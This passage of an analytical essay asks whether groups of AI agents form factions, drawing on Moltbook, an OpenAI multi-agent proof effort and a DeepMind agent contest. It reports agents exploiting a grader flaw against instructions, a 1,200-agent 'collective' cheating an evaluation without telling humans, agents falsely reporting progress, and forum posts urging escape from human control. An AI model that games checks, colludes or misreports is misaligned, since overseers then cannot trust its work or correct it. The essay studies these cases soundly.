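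Unlike the colours in the experiments, such labels carry useful information. A copy needs to know, for example, which colleague has the lease files. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only the information about their peers that the task requires, while the software that directs them keeps the rest. Hiding a label such as the model's developer or the department that pays for it is simple. Hiding roles is harder, since "lease specialist" both describes a skill and names a group.

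Division of labour may also create the kind of history that encouraged favouritism in Chen's societies. Most requests in the lease office will come from other lease copies, so its log will mostly record lease copies helping each other. A new copy might conclude that copies should put their own office first, even though the log only reflects who needed help. But real work gives copies better reasons to cooperate than the point-sharing game did, because a flood plan usually needs both offices.

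None of these experiments gave copies of one model a shared long-term objective and realistic job titles, so how often such titles would create factions is unknown. An operator could test this by adapting the shuffled-label experiment. The authority could swap the office names on some copies' messages for a day while leaving their files and tasks unchanged. If other copies' willingness to help changed with the names, the labels would be causing at least part of the division, and the authority could remove the labels without resetting any copies.

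## Observation of agents in use

Agents in everyday use have the long histories and varied inputs that most of the experiments left out. Observers can look for factions that arose without a researcher introducing the cause. But nobody ensures that these agents have the same weights, the same objective or comparable work, so it is hard to tell why they agree or disagree.

### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

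In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion forum like Reddit but meant only for AI agents. According to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), people set up an agent on their own computers, often with an open-source program called OpenClaw, gave it a few personality traits and told it to join. The agents could then post, comment and vote on one another's contributions.

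A religion called Crustafarianism appeared within days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates its founding post to 29 January. The post declared the Church of Molt open, with 63 seats for prophets remaining. According to New Humanist, the doctrine came from an agent called RenBot, "the Shellbreaker". In this doctrine, an agent begins life in "one brittle shell", its context window, and its identity scatters when the window's contents disappear. It survives by "molting", or shedding stale information and keeping what is true. RenBot supplied five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, some of which refer to programming ("Praise the bug report"). The church's website claimed 1,061 adherents.

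The religion was small on Moltbook. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined nine days of activity by 27,269 agents and counted 50 religious communities. The Crustafarian community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in every 900 posts. A second lobster faith, Crustianity, held a weekly vote on which new commandment to add to its scripture. There is no evidence that members of one faith had ever belonged to the other, as would be expected if the two had formed through a schism.

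### Whether agents founded it

Moltbook had few safeguards against people posing as agents. According to Huamani, researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the site's claimed 1.6 million agents. One of the researchers had told his agent to register a million accounts. He also found that he could post as any agent and edit any post.

Li tried to separate human from automated activity by timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who keeps stepping in will make them irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give more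 than 1.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% had a value above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. Li looked for the first agent to post about each of six subjects that had made headlines, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None of these agents was clearly autonomous, and the first to post about Crustafarianism had irregular timing. Posts about the religion fell from 0.51% to 0.18% of the total after a security breach took the site offline and owners had to reconnect their agents.

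Li concludes that people drove most of these episodes. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing. If each was a random draw from the classified agents, there would be about an even chance that none of the four was autonomous (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). A fad can also fade without anyone withdrawing support for it. Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against. The paper also contradicts itself about the restart, reporting in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did.

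Even a religion that no owner had asked for would be ambiguous evidence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Huamani quotes, points out that models learn from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on a site for AIs may simply write what people would expect to find there.

Agents that look like a group could also be controlled by one person. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate text, that would fit a single owner. The largest operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. These accounts agreed almost perfectly and kept to the same activity, so an observer who saw only the public posts could easily mistake them for a faction.

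Votes were also a poor guide to what the agents supported. Three of the four highest-scoring posts, which urged agents to break free of human control or seek autonomy, came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li found that these three accounts and a fourth produced about a third of the comments in the data, nearly all on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. Across the site, Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile ones.

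### A month of posts

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents from the site's opening to the end of February. They first tested whether agents behaved like the characters their owners had given them, by measuring how close each post and comment was in meaning to its author's description. They also paired posts with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, and set a threshold at the similarity that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. When compared with their own authors' descriptions, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded the threshold. Most agents' posts were therefore little closer in meaning to their author's description than to a randomly chosen agent's.

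The match also weakened with time among agents active for at least a week, with average similarity falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Feng and colleagues then compared each agent's posts before and after its most popular one. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts were less like the agent's description, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They take this as a sign that approval draws agents away from their stated identity.

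However, the comparison does not control for time, and agents were drifting anyway. More than half of the posts in the data were commands to create a digital token called mbc-20, and agents published over 350,000 of them on 9 February alone. An agent that posted these commands would appear to have abandoned its character, however popular it was.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of approval more carefully and found none. They divided each agent's posts into successive blocks and checked whether each block moved towards the high-scoring posts in the previous block and away from the low-scoring ones. The real scores predicted the agents' later posts no better than randomly shuffled scores did.

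The two results are compatible because an agent can move away from its description without moving towards whatever won votes. But only the second study shows what would have happened by chance, so it is the better evidence on whether approval changes behaviour.

Li and colleagues found little other sign that the agents influenced one another. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents changed somewhat between the first and second halves of their histories, but in no common direction, and the most active changed least. The average content of the site soon settled, while individual posts remained varied. The few agents that became prominent on any day differed from day to day.

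In the terms used for copies, the subjects the agents wrote about show dispersion without joint drift. This is weaker evidence about their goals, because agents can write about the same subject without sharing a goal, and vice versa.

The agents enforced some local customs. Feng and colleagues found at least one clear, recurring style of post in 130 of 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. When the token commands spread into communities devoted to other subjects, some agents objected that spam had driven out conversation. Of 886 posts about the spam in such communities, 305 were complaints, including some from communities that the commands had never reached. These complaints show that agents can defend a group's way of doing things, but an agent could complain about spam without any loyalty to the group.

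Open quarrels were less common than on Reddit. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. But hostile comments were more common below hostile posts (13.7%) than below other posts (3.6%). Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but agents that never read one another could produce the same pattern if they were each reacting to a provocative subject.

This reluctance to fight may come more from a lack of contact than from tolerance. In the month-long data, about two-thirds of posts received no comments, and 86% of agents took part in only one community. A faction needs members who help one another repeatedly, but Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

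### Why Moltbook says little about copies

The agents on Moltbook had different owners, different instructions and often different models. They also had no common objective, so they could not split over how to interpret it. When two agents disagreed about religion, the cause might have been their weights, their descriptions, what they had read on the site or a person typing for them. Copies in the river valley would differ only in the last few months of their history.

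Agreement on Moltbook is just as hard to interpret. Before the shutdown, about 17% of posts included the phrase "my human" or similar language. The site had given every agent a file of suggestions, one of which was to share something the agent had helped "your human" with. The agents could have picked up the phrase from that file rather than from each other, so its spread may not reflect a shared culture. In the valley, a written order that all the copies read could likewise make them look united before they had exchanged any messages.

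### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Teams of agents that work for one developer are closer to a population of copies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) adds that they sent 2.7 million messages. That would be about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour.

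OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that called for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and gave others versions that called for a proof that it can break down. The company also encouraged groups to try different approaches. OpenAI's account mentions no disputes, although this sort of division of labour could turn into rivalry. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and Live Science both describe a bitter argument over credit between people, not agents.

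Several features of the project would have kept the agents together even if they tended to split. One was that they worked on mathematics, where a proof checker either accepts an argument or rejects it, so no group could reinterpret the standard. No checker can settle the question facing the copies in the valley, which is whether the lower fields should go to the marsh or the farms.

The agents also had little chance to form separate traditions. They could send messages only within their own group, but OpenAI later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and gave groups new prompts based on them. It also moved agents from other problems to this one and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. These steps partly served as a central interpreter and partly as a reset.

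OpenAI wrote its account to announce a proof and quoted none of the messages. Some groups may have argued for hours over a dead end. The account mentions no disputes, which shows only that none stopped the project or seemed worth reporting.

### A team that divided over a rule

The closest published case of division inside a team comes from a Google DeepMind paper, summarised in the newsletter *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). A hundred agents running on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems under the same instructions, which forbade cheating. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. In the first hour they solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34.

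The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Response to the flaw | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, warned others or reported it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without learning of it |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 opposed using it and 14 used it. One whistleblower filed formal reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until the contest was honest again. Another denounced the whole event on the public board.

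Part of the disagreement was about what the instructions meant. The instructions included a warning that the grader would detect any cheating and give it no credit. Some agents saw false solutions enter the library and concluded that the warning was a bluff. They had read the same warning as the whistleblowers but no longer treated it as binding. This reinterpretation took less than half an hour, and the same kind could divide copies in the valley.

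But the agents also competed with each other for credit. A problem left the pool as soon as any agent solved it, so an honest agent could lose a problem it was working on to one that cheated. Some of the agents that switched to cheating gave this as their reason. Each agent's goal was therefore partly indexical, since it included the agent's own score as well as the team's. Without the competition, an agent that found the flaw would have had less to gain from using it, and the others would have had less reason to do the same.

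The two sides also fall short of being factions. Some of the converts reported the flaw and proposed repairs while using it, so the camps overlapped. It is unclear from Clark's summary whether whistleblowers helped one another with their proofs more than they helped the rest. They had no way to remove a false solution, and nobody was reading the channel for complaints. People who feel unheard are more willing to leave a group. The boycott is the closest thing here to a departure, but the contest ended before anyone could have organised one.

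Agents can also unite. An essay on Dwarkesh describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents with similar tasks that formed what they called a "collective" to cheat on an evaluation. Many noticed that the collective's conduct was unethical, but none tried to alert a human, and the essay describes no rival faction. The DeepMind team behaved differently, which is a reason not to treat either outcome as typical. The two groups ran on different models, and their members had different things to gain.

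### Public trials

AI Village, an experiment by the British non-profit Sage, lets the public watch agents work on shared tasks. *Bot on earth?*, a news feature about it, reports marked differences between the agents. Gemini tended to expect catastrophe, and Claude praised its own work lavishly regardless of the results. During a contest to play as many online games as possible, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking stopped playing and built spreadsheets to track who was winning.

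The spreadsheets are a small example of goal drift, since the agent replaced its task with a related one. But each agent in these examples ran on a different model, so the differences between them could come entirely from the models' weights. A trial of copies would have to give every agent the same model and the same goal, and leave them running for months with separate memories. No one seems to have published logs from such a trial.

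Observers could not judge such a trial from the agents' own reports alone. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1 reported good progress in a game of mahjong solitaire it had not played, and OpenAI's o3 planned to email groups that did not exist. If a copy in the valley wrote that it had sent its flood plan to the lease office, an observer would have to check that the plan had arrived before counting the claim as evidence of cooperation.

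### What observation can't settle without controls

DeepMind ran its team of agents only once, so nobody can tell why some agents cheated and others blew the whistle. Repeated runs from the same starting point would help identify the cause. If about a quarter of the agents objected each time, but different ones, the likely cause would be random sampling. If the same agents objected each time, the cause would more likely be something particular to them, such as the order in which they received problems. Another run in which agents shared all the credit would show how much of the division came from competition.

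Observers also need to know what agents would have done without communicating. In the experiments on car subsidies, some groups that seemed to reach agreement through discussion would have reached it anyway. Nobody can rerun Moltbook with its comments switched off, but a developer could make this comparison with its own agents by starting two populations from the same saved state, giving them the same work, and letting the agents in only one population exchange messages.

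Observing agents over a long period introduces its own bias, because some agents disappear. Of 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in the first days of Moltbook, 474 never posted again. Studies of how agents change over a month describe only those whose owners kept them running, and these may have differed from the rest at the start. Operators in an ordinary company would probably shut down copies that caused trouble, so the remaining copies would look more united than the original population was.

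Published cases are also a biased sample. Newspapers covered a lobster religion with 51 subscribers but not the thousands of agent teams that did their work without incident. Companies, however, have reasons not to disclose conflicts among their agents. Neither the number of reported divisions nor the number of uneventful successes therefore shows how often divisions occur.

Even an honest count would need to cover many teams. Suppose one team in twenty develops factions over a few months. Someone who watched ten teams would have a 60% chance of seeing none (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and would need to watch about 60 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Navier–Stokes team had 10,000 members, but it counts as only one observation, and it lasted less than four days.
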